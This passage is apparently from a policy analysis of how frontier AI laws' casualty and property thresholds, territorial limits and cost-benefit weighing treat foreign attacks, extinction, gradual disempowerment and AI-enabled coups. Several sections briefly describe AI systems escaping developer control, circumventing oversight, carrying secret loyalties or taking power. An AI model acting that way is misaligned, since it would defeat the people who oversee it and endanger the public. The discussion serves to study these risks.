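An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures nobody falls below a threshold of 50 wherever it happens. Removing a territorial limit would therefore not bring such an attack in Jakarta under the definition.

A territorial limit changes the result only when the total casualty count is above 50 but the count inside the territory is not. If the total is 50 or less, the threshold excludes the event with or without the limit. For evenly spread harm, the limit makes a difference in the United States when the total is between 51 and about 1,200, and in California when it is between 51 and about 10,400. For an attack entirely abroad, it makes a difference at every total above 50.

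The table compares five events under a US law with a threshold of 50.

| Event | Total casualties | US count | Result without a territorial limit | Result with a territorial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in Los Angeles | 30 | 30 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Attack in Jakarta | 30 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Attack in Los Angeles | 200 | 200 | Counts | Counts |
| Attack in Jakarta | 200 | 0 | Counts | Excluded |
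| Evenly spread pandemic | 5,000 | About 209 | Counts | Counts |

Only the Jakarta attack with 200 casualties has a different result in the last two columns.

New York legislators changed the RAISE Act's casualty threshold without adding a territorial limit. The original act applied to harms that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, according to the law firm Cooley's note *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act lowered this to more than 50. An attack with 80 casualties in Albany would have fallen below the original threshold but would meet the new one. If a court read the act as counting only harm in New York, the same attack in Jakarta would count as zero casualties under both versions.

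California also lowered its threshold to 50 casualties, from 100 in the draft that the California Assembly analysis describes. If harm is spread evenly worldwide and only casualties in California count, this reduces the total needed to cross the threshold from about 20,700 casualties to about 10,400.

If a law counts only domestic casualties, lowering its threshold cannot make it cover an attack whose victims are all abroad. Even with a threshold of one, 200 deaths in Jakarta would count as zero. A legislature has to change or clarify the territorial limit to cover those deaths, and lower the threshold to cover attacks that kill 30 people.

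A lower threshold makes more events count, but it doesn't necessarily make a law stronger overall, because the law's strength also depends on its duties and penalties. New York's amendment also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Cooley notes. In California, the final amendments narrowed SB 53 in several other ways, including dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

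### The $1 billion property test

The formula also works for the American laws' $1 billion property test, with *D* as total damage in dollars, *T* as $1 billion and *s* as the share of the damage inside the jurisdiction. Meeting either the casualty test or the property test is enough, so a regulator doesn't have to put a money value on lives to add deaths and damage together. An event with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither test.

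The United States has a much larger share of the world's property than of its people. GEM Foundation's *Global Exposure Model* (2026), a dataset for estimating earthquake losses, puts the replacement cost of the world's homes, commercial buildings and industrial buildings at $304 trillion, of which $105 trillion, or about 35%, is in the United States. If damage were spread in proportion to the value of buildings, US damage would pass the $1 billion threshold when the worldwide total reached about $2.9 billion. That total is about three times the threshold, compared with about 24 times for casualties.

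Mexico shows how much this depends on wealth. GEM Foundation's *North America Exposure Model* (2026) lists Mexico as having 128.5 million people and buildings worth $5.2 trillion. The United States has two to three times as many people but about twenty times as much building value. If Mexico had the same property test, worldwide damage would have to reach about $58 billion before Mexico's share exceeded $1 billion.

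Worldwide property damage would have to be higher to cross the threshold in the EU than in the United States, although worldwide casualties could be lower. GEM Foundation's *Europe Exposure Model* lists building values for twelve of the larger EU members, which add up to about $46 trillion. Including the remaining members would bring the total to at most about $59 trillion. These figures give the EU between 15% and 20% of the world's building value, so evenly spread damage would have to total between $5 billion and $7 billion worldwide to cross the threshold there.

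These property figures are rougher than the population figures because they cover only buildings, while SB 53 covers "tangible or intangible property". UBS's *Understanding the forces shaping wealth today* (2026) puts a similar share of the world's personal wealth, 35.7%, in the United States. But personal wealth includes shares in companies, and SB 53 does not count a loss in the value of equity, so the UBS figure only modestly supports using 35%.

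The 96% baseline depends heavily on the assumption that attackers choose locations in proportion to population. If they chose in proportion to building value instead, the chance that an attack would fall outside the United States would drop to about 65%. That might be a better starting estimate for attackers who want to cause expensive damage, though they too would have other reasons for choosing a target.

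The location of a property loss can be harder to determine than the location of a death. If a cyberattack on a data centre in Jakarta destroys an American company's records, a regulator could place the loss either where the computers were or where the owner is based. If the owner's location decides, an attack entirely abroad could cause more than $1 billion in domestic damage. The exclusion for equity limits this argument, since a $5 billion fall in the value of the developer's own shares after the nerve agent attack would not count.

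## Extinction and global disempowerment under a territorial limit

The argument that human extinction counts even under a law limited to domestic casualties has two premises:

1. Extinction kills every resident of every jurisdiction.
2. Every jurisdiction has more residents than its law's casualty threshold.
3. Therefore, extinction crosses the casualty threshold of every such law, even one that counts only domestic casualties.

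### What the argument about extinction proves

Extinction would kill every resident of the jurisdiction, so it would fall within a territorial limit no matter where the catastrophe began or which company built the AI model. Adding the words "anywhere in the world" to a harm definition would not change whether extinction counts.

The premise about population has at least one exception. *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024) describes a British territory in the South Pacific with about 31 residents. If Pitcairn copied California's threshold and counted only local casualties, human extinction would not cross it unless enough visitors were on the islands. The premise still holds for any jurisdiction likely to regulate a frontier model.

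The premise about killing also has a remote possible exception. Humanity could die out because people stopped having children, and a definition based on deaths and injuries might then count nobody. The result therefore depends on how extinction happens.

An extinction would also have to meet the other conditions in the American definitions, such as resulting from a single incident and involving one of the listed acts by a frontier model. If a model escaped its developer's control and released an engineered virus that killed everyone, that would probably meet all of them, but a slower extinction might not.

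A law that includes extinction in its definition of harm may still do little to prevent it. SB 53 sets no maximum level of acceptable risk. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reduces the risks. A developer could apparently comply while openly tolerating a high risk of extinction, as long as it stayed within its stated limits. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

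Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, so it can help only if the Attorney General sues earlier, over a missing document or a broken commitment.

### Disempowerment without casualties

Global disempowerment, like extinction, would harm people in every jurisdiction, but it might not meet the thresholds in the American laws. Those thresholds are based on deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and people can lose control of their future without any of these.

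Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any AI system planning a takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after them. Competition would encourage this replacement, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge of every decision could fall behind rivals that didn't.

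Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's position in another. Companies that profited from automation could spend the money lobbying for more automation. A government could tax those companies and give the money to citizens, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain prosperous and may even enjoy less crime and better public services, but lose influence. They might still vote, but AI systems would draft the laws, advise the politicians and run the administration. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

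Relative disempowerment might cause no casualties. The total *D* in the previous section's formula would then be zero, and so would the national count *s* × *D*, for any share *s*. Removing a territorial limit is equivalent to setting *s* to 1, so it would not change the result.

| Event | Total casualties | US count with a territorial limit | Count without a territorial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
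| Attack in Jakarta | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 342.6 million | 8.2 billion |
| Global disempowerment without casualties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A clause that counted casualties worldwide would therefore bring the Jakarta attack under the law but not disempowerment, which the definition misses because of the kinds of harm it lists.

The property test might cover a faster takeover. If AI systems escaped human control and stole more than $1 billion, the theft could meet California's definition even if nobody was hurt. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require theft, because companies run by AI could buy land and energy lawfully. Workers' lost wages are probably not "damage to, or loss of, property", because they are future income, and SB 53 excludes a fall in the value of shares.

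SB 53 mentions loss of control but mostly ties it to the same thresholds. For example, a large developer's framework must cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use, but only as a source of catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act could cover a global disempowerment that California's law misses, even though only the EU's definition mentions a territory. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which could cover a loss of control in which nobody dies. The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market, but a loss of human control in every country would almost certainly have one.

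American legislators could close this gap by listing loss of human control as a harm, but they would need a way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They acknowledge that measurement is difficult, partly because there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people.

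Many of these indicators could be national statistics. For example, labour's share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. American data alone would show a steep fall, although such a fall would not prove that people had lost control. A law that used several such indicators could detect a worldwide loss of influence even with a territorial limit.

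### Slow harm and the single-incident requirement

Disempowerment might eventually kill people. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction. In a sympathetic response, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Casualties would then pass 50 in almost every country, but the American definitions would still require them to arise from a single incident.

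If companies run by AI outbid people for farmland and energy over twenty years, and millions starved as food prices rose, it would be hard to identify one incident that caused the deaths. Buying farmland also isn't one of the listed acts, and many developers' models would have contributed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process involving many agents, without a single defining event.

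Extinction could fall outside the American definitions if it came at the end of such a decline. The casualty count would cross the threshold in almost every country, consistent with the numbered argument, but the event would not meet the other conditions, so counting deaths worldwide would still leave it outside the definitions.

A regulator might still find a qualifying incident near the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event could count as a single incident if it was a cyberattack that an AI system carried out on its own. SB 53 calls for courts to construe it liberally, so a California court might treat several months of harm from one escaped model as one incident. It would be much harder for a court to treat decades of ordinary commerce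 that way.

Critics question whether disempowerment would be as complete or as quiet as Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, points out that people would still own companies and other assets after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned. It adds that the leaders of the main AI companies and countries would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost their own power. The notes conclude that the most convincing scenarios either involve misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intend) or leave power with a small group of humans. They describe scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved as seeming about ten times less likely.

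Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them, and that someone can keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king now has little say over the money. Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose their power through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed after conflicts with their legislatures, and the threat of more violence helped persuade later monarchs to give up power.

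These disagreements affect whether a harm definition would cover disempowerment more than they affect how much a territorial limit matters. If a small group kept all the power, most people in every country would still lose their influence, and a casualty threshold would miss this if nobody died. If misaligned AI took over by force, there could be heavy casualties in many countries, and the American definitions would work better. According to the notes, a gradual process would give people time to respond, but a law that applies only once there is a risk of 50 casualties would be a poor way to detect the early stages.

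Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. People notice what is happening to their societies and organise for and against new technology. Jedlička therefore considers major social conflict possible, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people would act on their expectations of it. The argument rests on social theory and historical analogies, which make conflict plausible but do not show how many people would die.

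If disempowerment led to conflict, there would be casualties to count, but only in particular places. If riots over automation killed 200 people in Brazil, a count limited to the United States would be zero, even though people were losing influence everywhere. A worldwide count would include the 200 deaths, but they would probably still not meet the American definitions, because humans would have killed them and no frontier model would have committed a listed act.

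### Catastrophes that spare one country

The argument about extinction also fails if some people survive inside the territory that the definition covers. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, looked for island countries that could keep functioning after an event that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared most resilient. An AI system could conceivably cause such an event through a cyberattack that set off a nuclear war. An Australian definition with a territorial limit would then not count billions of deaths in other countries.

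But a country can survive as a functioning society with far more than 50 casualties. A refuge in Boyd and Wilson's sense could lose thousands of people and still succeed. The US count would stay at or below 50 only if the event harmed no more than about one American in seven million.

New Zealand would probably suffer more than 50 casualties in a nuclear winter despite its favourable position. Boyd and Wilson found that a loss of trade would threaten its energy supply and access to essential components, and that poor preparation could lead to rapid societal breakdown. In an online summary of an earlier version of the study, they explain that New Zealand could grow enough food but still have trouble harvesting, refrigerating and transporting it.

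Some of the resulting deaths would raise a question of causation. If a patient in Auckland died because imported medicine ran out, a regulator would have to decide whether that death arose from a cyberattack on another continent. SB 53 requires only that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the deaths, so a law with the same wording could plausibly count the death.

An island could avoid casualties more completely in a pandemic, by closing its borders before the disease arrived. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* uses 14 measures to score island countries from 0 to 1 as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scores 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. If terrorists used a frontier model to create a virus that killed most of humanity, and New Zealand kept it out, the country's casualty count could be close to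 zero. A New Zealand law with a territorial limit would then treat the pandemic the same way as the Jakarta attack.

Extinction is certain to exceed a jurisdiction's domestic death threshold, but a lesser catastrophe may not be. Whether it exceeds the threshold depends on how many people die in that jurisdiction, not on how many survive worldwide. A disaster that killed 1% of the people in every country would cross a threshold of 50 deaths almost everywhere, while one that killed most of humanity could still fall below it in a country that escaped.

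Complete escape from a global catastrophe seems unlikely. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different places would cope with nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other dangers. It found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation.

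The possibility of escape also matters little for existing frontier AI laws. None of the five islands that Boyd and Wilson identified is in the United States, the EU or China. In the severe nuclear winter described in their earlier summary, which they treat as a likely worst case, US food production falls by about 99%, so American casualties would be far above 50.

A collapse confined to one region is a more realistic problem. Jehn and colleagues note that researchers most often define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. That is about 820 million people today, more than twice the US population, and all of them could live outside the United States. The victims of a smaller disaster could also all live abroad. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that cut off electricity across South Asia for months, failures in food storage, transport and fertiliser supply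 could kill millions of people there.

The US count might stay low throughout such a collapse. American companies would lose customers and suppliers, but lost sales may not qualify as property damage, and falling share prices would not. A US regulator bound by a territorial limit could therefore have no more basis for counting millions of deaths in South Asia than for counting 200 in Jakarta.

### Seizures of power in one country

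People can also lose control of their government in just one country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI that outperformed human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking could remove this obstacle in several ways:

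- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that leader.
- Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the military later adopted.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack military equipment.

For every other country, a coup of this kind is like a local attack. If AI-controlled drones killed 200 people while a general seized power in Suderland, the US count would be zero under a territorial limit and 200 without one. A worldwide clause could make a difference here, but not in a global disempowerment without casualties.

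It would help only with some coups, because there would be no casualties to count if the general took power without bloodshed. Forethought also describes a slower route, in which a head of state uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecution until nobody can effectively oppose the government. That process might cause few casualties and involve no single incident.

The list of qualifying acts might also exclude deaths from a coup, even one in Washington. An AI system that followed a general's orders would not have evaded its user's control, and if the general supervised the attack closely, the system would not have acted without human oversight either.

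More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, although they have since become rarer. For any one country, almost all of them happened abroad. But Forethought argues that AI could make coups possible even in established democracies, so past coups may be a poor guide to where future ones would happen.

A coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to global disempowerment. Forethought identifies that country as the United States, with China as a possible successor. If AI gave the country overwhelming superiority over others, the coup's leaders could effectively take control of the rest of the world, and they might use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

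A territorial limit would work badly for other countries in this situation. If France had a law like California's that counted only casualties in France, a violent coup in Washington would not cross its threshold. If the new American rulers later took control of France without causing casualties there, the law would miss that too. By then, French regulators might no longer be free to act.

A territorial limit would not exclude the coup's casualties under American law, because the coup would be domestic. But the people who had seized power could control the agencies and courts that enforce federal law. SB 53 excludes only "lawful" federal government activity, and the new rulers would have considerable influence over what counted as lawful.

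## How much a nation's own losses weigh against the world's

A territorial limit can matter a great deal for extinction if a law uses a weighing test, because the result then depends on the size of the loss and not only on whether it crosses a threshold. Counting only Americans leaves out about 96% of the people an extinction would kill.

### A $2 billion safeguard

US agencies usually weigh a rule's effects in money. To include deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risks that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $13 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March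 2026, gives $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. The examples below assume $13 million.

Suppose a safeguard on frontier AI models cuts the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. At $13 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $1.30 per person. The total is about $440 million for 340 million Americans and about $10.7 billion for the world's 8.2 billion people. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, it fails a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans but passes one that counts everyone.

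| Cut in extinction risk | Value counting Americans | Value counting everybody | Is it worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $44 million | $1.1 billion | No, on either count |
| 1 in 10 million | $440 million | $10.7 billion | Only if everybody counts |
| 1 in 10,000 | $440 billion | $10.7 trillion | Yes, on either count |

The safeguard breaks even if it reduces extinction risk by about 1 in 2.2 million when only Americans count, or by about 1 in 53 million when everybody does. The territorial limit changes the decision only if the reduction falls between those two values, which differ by a factor of 24 because the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States. Nobody can currently measure a change in extinction risk that small, so a disagreement about the size of the reduction could easily matter more than the choice of whom to count.

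The range is much wider for a small country. For Malta's 588,000 people, the same one-in-ten-million cut in extinction risk is worth only about $760,000, even at the American value per life. Extinction would cross a threshold of 50 deaths there, but a regulator who weighed only Maltese lives could justify almost no spending to prevent it.

The worldwide figure uses the American value for every life. People in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety, so a value based on what they would pay is lower. If foreign lives averaged $1.3 million, the cut would be worth about $1.5 billion worldwide and the safeguard would fail again. It passes only if the average foreign value is at least about $2 million. A law with no territorial limit could therefore still give foreign deaths little weight.

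If a nation counts only its own losses, preventing the nerve agent attack on Jakarta is worth nothing, however likely the attack is. If it counts everyone's, preventing the 200 deaths is worth $2.6 billion, so a safeguard that lowers the chance of the attack by ten percentage points is worth $260 million. If that safeguard cost $50 million, it would be worth buying only if foreign deaths counted.

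Indirect effects can raise the domestic value above zero. The attack might kill American visitors, disrupt trade or show other groups a method that they later use in the United States. If the foreign attack raised the chance of a similar attack on an American city by five percentage points, preventing it would be worth $130 million to Americans. A domestic count can legitimately include these effects, but estimates of them would be largely guesswork.

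### Shulman and Thornley's case from self-interest

The last row of the table suggests that self-interest alone could justify large spending if governments can cut the risk by enough. Shulman and Thornley make the strongest case that governments can do this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They apply standard cost-benefit analysis to the US government, and their main calculation counts only American lives.

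Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Because the world population is below nine billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe, if one occurs, is at least five in nine. After allowing for people who die of other causes first, they conclude that Americans alive today have on average about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

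They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccine prototypes and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

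1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, because it comes later than the spending, leaves $646 billion.

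The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost by about $246 billion. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on valuing future people. They consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

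Counting only domestic lives leaves out more than 96% of the lives saved, since a 1-in-1,000 cut in the risk of at least five billion deaths saves at least five million people on average. The package still passes the cost-benefit test because the assumed cut in risk is so large. At a cost of $400 billion, it would break even with a cut of about 1 in 1,600. The weakest step in the argument is the defense of the 1-in-1,000 figure. Shulman and Thornley present it mainly as a low bar that the measures plausibly meet, without modelling how each measure would reduce the risk.

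The estimate of AI risk is also uncertain, and could be too high or too low. Ord's 10% assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, which now looks slow. Spreading the risk evenly over a century could also understate it for the next decade.

In comments on an online copy of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord doubted that the calculation would secure enough funding. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and by Ord's estimate its government uses a value per life about a fifth as high. The same package would therefore look about 25 times worse there, and even the more favourable American ratio of about 20 would fall to roughly 0.8, slightly too low to pass.

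Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysis should test each additional part of a package, because a few very effective measures can make the whole package pass even if others aren't worth their cost. Thornley accepted the point but replied that the main calculation was deliberately conservative and left out smaller catastrophes, so each measure might plausibly pass alone. The AI part seems fairly likely to pass. Shulman and Thornley put its cost at up to $10 billion, and on their conservative assumptions it would break even if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

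The pandemic measures have support that doesn't rely on forecasts of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries too small to justify a measure alone could share its cost. A $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on their conservative figures but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord agreed in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that cooperation would help, but warned that international agreements are hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cost-benefit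 analysis had suggested that the United States would benefit from acting alone and would benefit even more from joint action.

Cooperation wouldn't give the United States the same reason to prevent an attack that could only happen in Jakarta, because Americans gain nothing directly from preventing it. A domestic count could still include what Americans would pay out of concern for other people, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. If each American would give $1 to prevent the attack, that would add $340 million. Some economists exclude such concern because people who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs to them, and the two can cancel out. That objection is weaker here, since people in Jakarta would pay little of the cost of an American safeguard.

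### Circular A-4

US agencies decide whom to count using Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents. They should report effects abroad separately, as Auffhammer noted in a critique of a 2018 proposal on vehicle efficiency. An agency that followed this guidance could describe 200 deaths in Jakarta but would leave them out of its main total.

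OMB's 2023 revision gave agencies more scope to count foreign effects. It explained when they could consider the global effects of their regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. One argument for doing so is that other countries may be more willing to sign agreements with a government that counts harm to their people. In *Advice on guidance*, an official peer reviewer of the draft accepted that this effect could be positive but considered negotiation and compliance too uncertain. The reviewer wanted the primary analysis to cover only US citizens and residents within the country's borders.

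The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded it in February 2025, less than a year after it first applied, and reinstated the 2003 version. Two months later, OMB's director restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94, the parallel guidance for federal spending programmes such as Shulman and Thornley's package, in a memorandum titled *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025).

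These circulars are guidance, so an administration can change them without Congress, and they leave agencies some freedom. Legal Planet's *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2018) acknowledges that many cost-benefit analyses include only domestic effects, but argues that the Environmental Protection Agency may count global climate damage and needs a cogent explanation for ignoring it. It also says courts are unlikely to make the agency count that damage.

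### The social cost of carbon

Climate policy offers a measured example of how much an estimate can change when it counts only domestic damage. The social cost of carbon is the estimated long-term economic damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, while the first Trump administration counted only damage in the United States.

*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, compares global and domestic estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, in 2018 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. For a ton emitted in 2020, the global estimate is $50 and the domestic estimate is $7. For 2050, they are $82 and $11. Both sets came from the same economic models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the territorial limit fairly well. Resources for the Future's *Casey Wichman on global versus domestic benefits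 in assessing US climate action* similarly puts the reduction from counting only domestic damage at up to 86%.

A cut of that size can reverse a decision. If a regulation prevented 100 million tons of emissions in 2020, the climate benefit would be $5 billion counting global harm and $700 million counting only domestic harm. If the regulation cost $2 billion, its benefit would exceed its cost only on the global count, as with the safeguard against extinction.

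Counting only domestic losses divides the carbon figure by about seven but the value of preventing extinction by 24. The gap probably arises because climate models measure damage in money, and the United States has a larger share of the world's economy than of its people. Greenhouse gases also mix throughout the atmosphere, so a ton emitted anywhere does some damage in the United States, whereas a nerve agent attack in Jakarta can have no direct domestic cost.

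Critics of the domestic figure argue that it misses harm to Americans. Auffhammer considers the global number economically correct because emissions and their consequences for US citizens don't stop at the border. The Institute for Policy Integrity makes a similar argument based on the interconnected economy. The argument would also apply to the regional collapse in South Asia described in the previous section, which would hurt American companies and consumers. It applies less to an attack with few effects outside one city.

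Other published figures combine the territorial limit with different assumptions. The first Trump administration's estimate went as low as $1 per ton, partly because it used a 7% discount rate. The Biden administration's last figure was $190, according to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The gap between the two is therefore a poor measure of the effect of counting only domestic losses.

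In the current policy, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law requires more, and not to put a dollar value on those effects even where they must estimate emissions. The stated reason was that monetary estimates are too uncertain, partly because they depend on forecasts of technology, population and economic growth. An opponent of AI regulation could say the same about estimates of extinction risk. But the memorandum covers only greenhouse gases, so it doesn't govern how agencies weigh deaths from AI.

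### Future generations

The discount rate determines how much weight harm to future people receives. The 2003 circular advised agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 version replaced them with a rate that started at 2% and gradually fell to 1.1% for effects about 150 years ahead, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $1,200 today at 7% a year, and about $138,000 at a steady 2%.

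Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, which raises a further dispute over how much to count them. Suppose an analyst gave full weight to 100 future generations of 340 million Americans each, without discounting. The domestic value of cutting extinction risk by one in ten million would rise from $440 million to about $45 billion, and the $2 billion safeguard would pass easily even without counting foreigners. Including future people could matter more than removing the territorial limit.

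Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, often argue that the loss of possible future lives is the main reason to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley reject this argument as a basis for government policy. Many people don't accept its premise, and applying it consistently would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that democratic governments couldn't sustain such a policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much because the most effective measures already pass it.

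Ord replied in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that people can value future generations and still limit the sacrifices a government may impose. He also thought appeals to the future could win over voters and politicians who find cost-benefit analysis boring or repellent. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that many measures against global catastrophes are probably worth their cost by ordinary standards, but dispute the claim that preventing extinction deserves special priority because of future people.

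Shulman and Thornley would count future people to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them. At $5 per American per year, this would justify spending up to $1.65 billion annually on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. Public support for such spending may depend on how people think about extinction. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences.

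### The weighing test in the FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. It doesn't specify whose gains and losses to weigh, with no mention of Americans, foreigners or future generations, and it doesn't require anyone to express the comparison in dollars.

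The test would apply mainly through independent verification organizations. The Commerce Department would license these private bodies to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards achieve acceptable mitigation.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing words could matter. Suppose an AI model would bring $30 billion in benefits to Americans and $50 billion to the whole world, including Americans, but carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $13 million per life, the expected loss is $4.4 billion for Americans and $107 billion for the whole world.

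| Benefits counted | Risks counted | Benefits | Catastrophic risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' | Americans' | $30 billion | $4.4 billion | Pass |
| Everybody's | Everybody's | $50 billion | $107 billion | Fail |
| Americans' | Everybody's | $30 billion | $107 billion | Fail |
| Everybody's | Americans' | $50 billion | $4.4 billion | Pass |

Counting only the benefits and risks to Americans favours this model, because Americans receive 60% of the benefits and bear about 4% of the risk. A similar bias is likely for any model whose developer and main customers are in the United States. The last row is the hardest to defend because it counts foreign customers' financial gains from the model but not their deaths.

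Adding a 10% chance of the Jakarta attack would not change any of the four results, because it would add only $260 million to the worldwide risk and nothing to the domestic one. Even a certain attack would add only $2.6 billion. When a verifier weighs a whole model, a territorial limit can therefore matter more for extinction than for an attack abroad, the reverse of its effect under a threshold. Even on a worldwide count, a model could pass the test without a $50 million safeguard that would prevent the attack, because the model's total benefits are much larger than the harm. Comparing each safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents would avoid this, but the bill's definition doesn't clearly require that.

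A territorial reading could also exclude the Jakarta attack from the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so the verifier would never weigh it. If only American losses count, an attack that harms people and property only in Jakarta meets neither the casualty threshold nor the alternative threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage. Extinction would still meet the definition, but the verifier would have to decide separately whether its magnitude was 340 million deaths or 8.2 billion.

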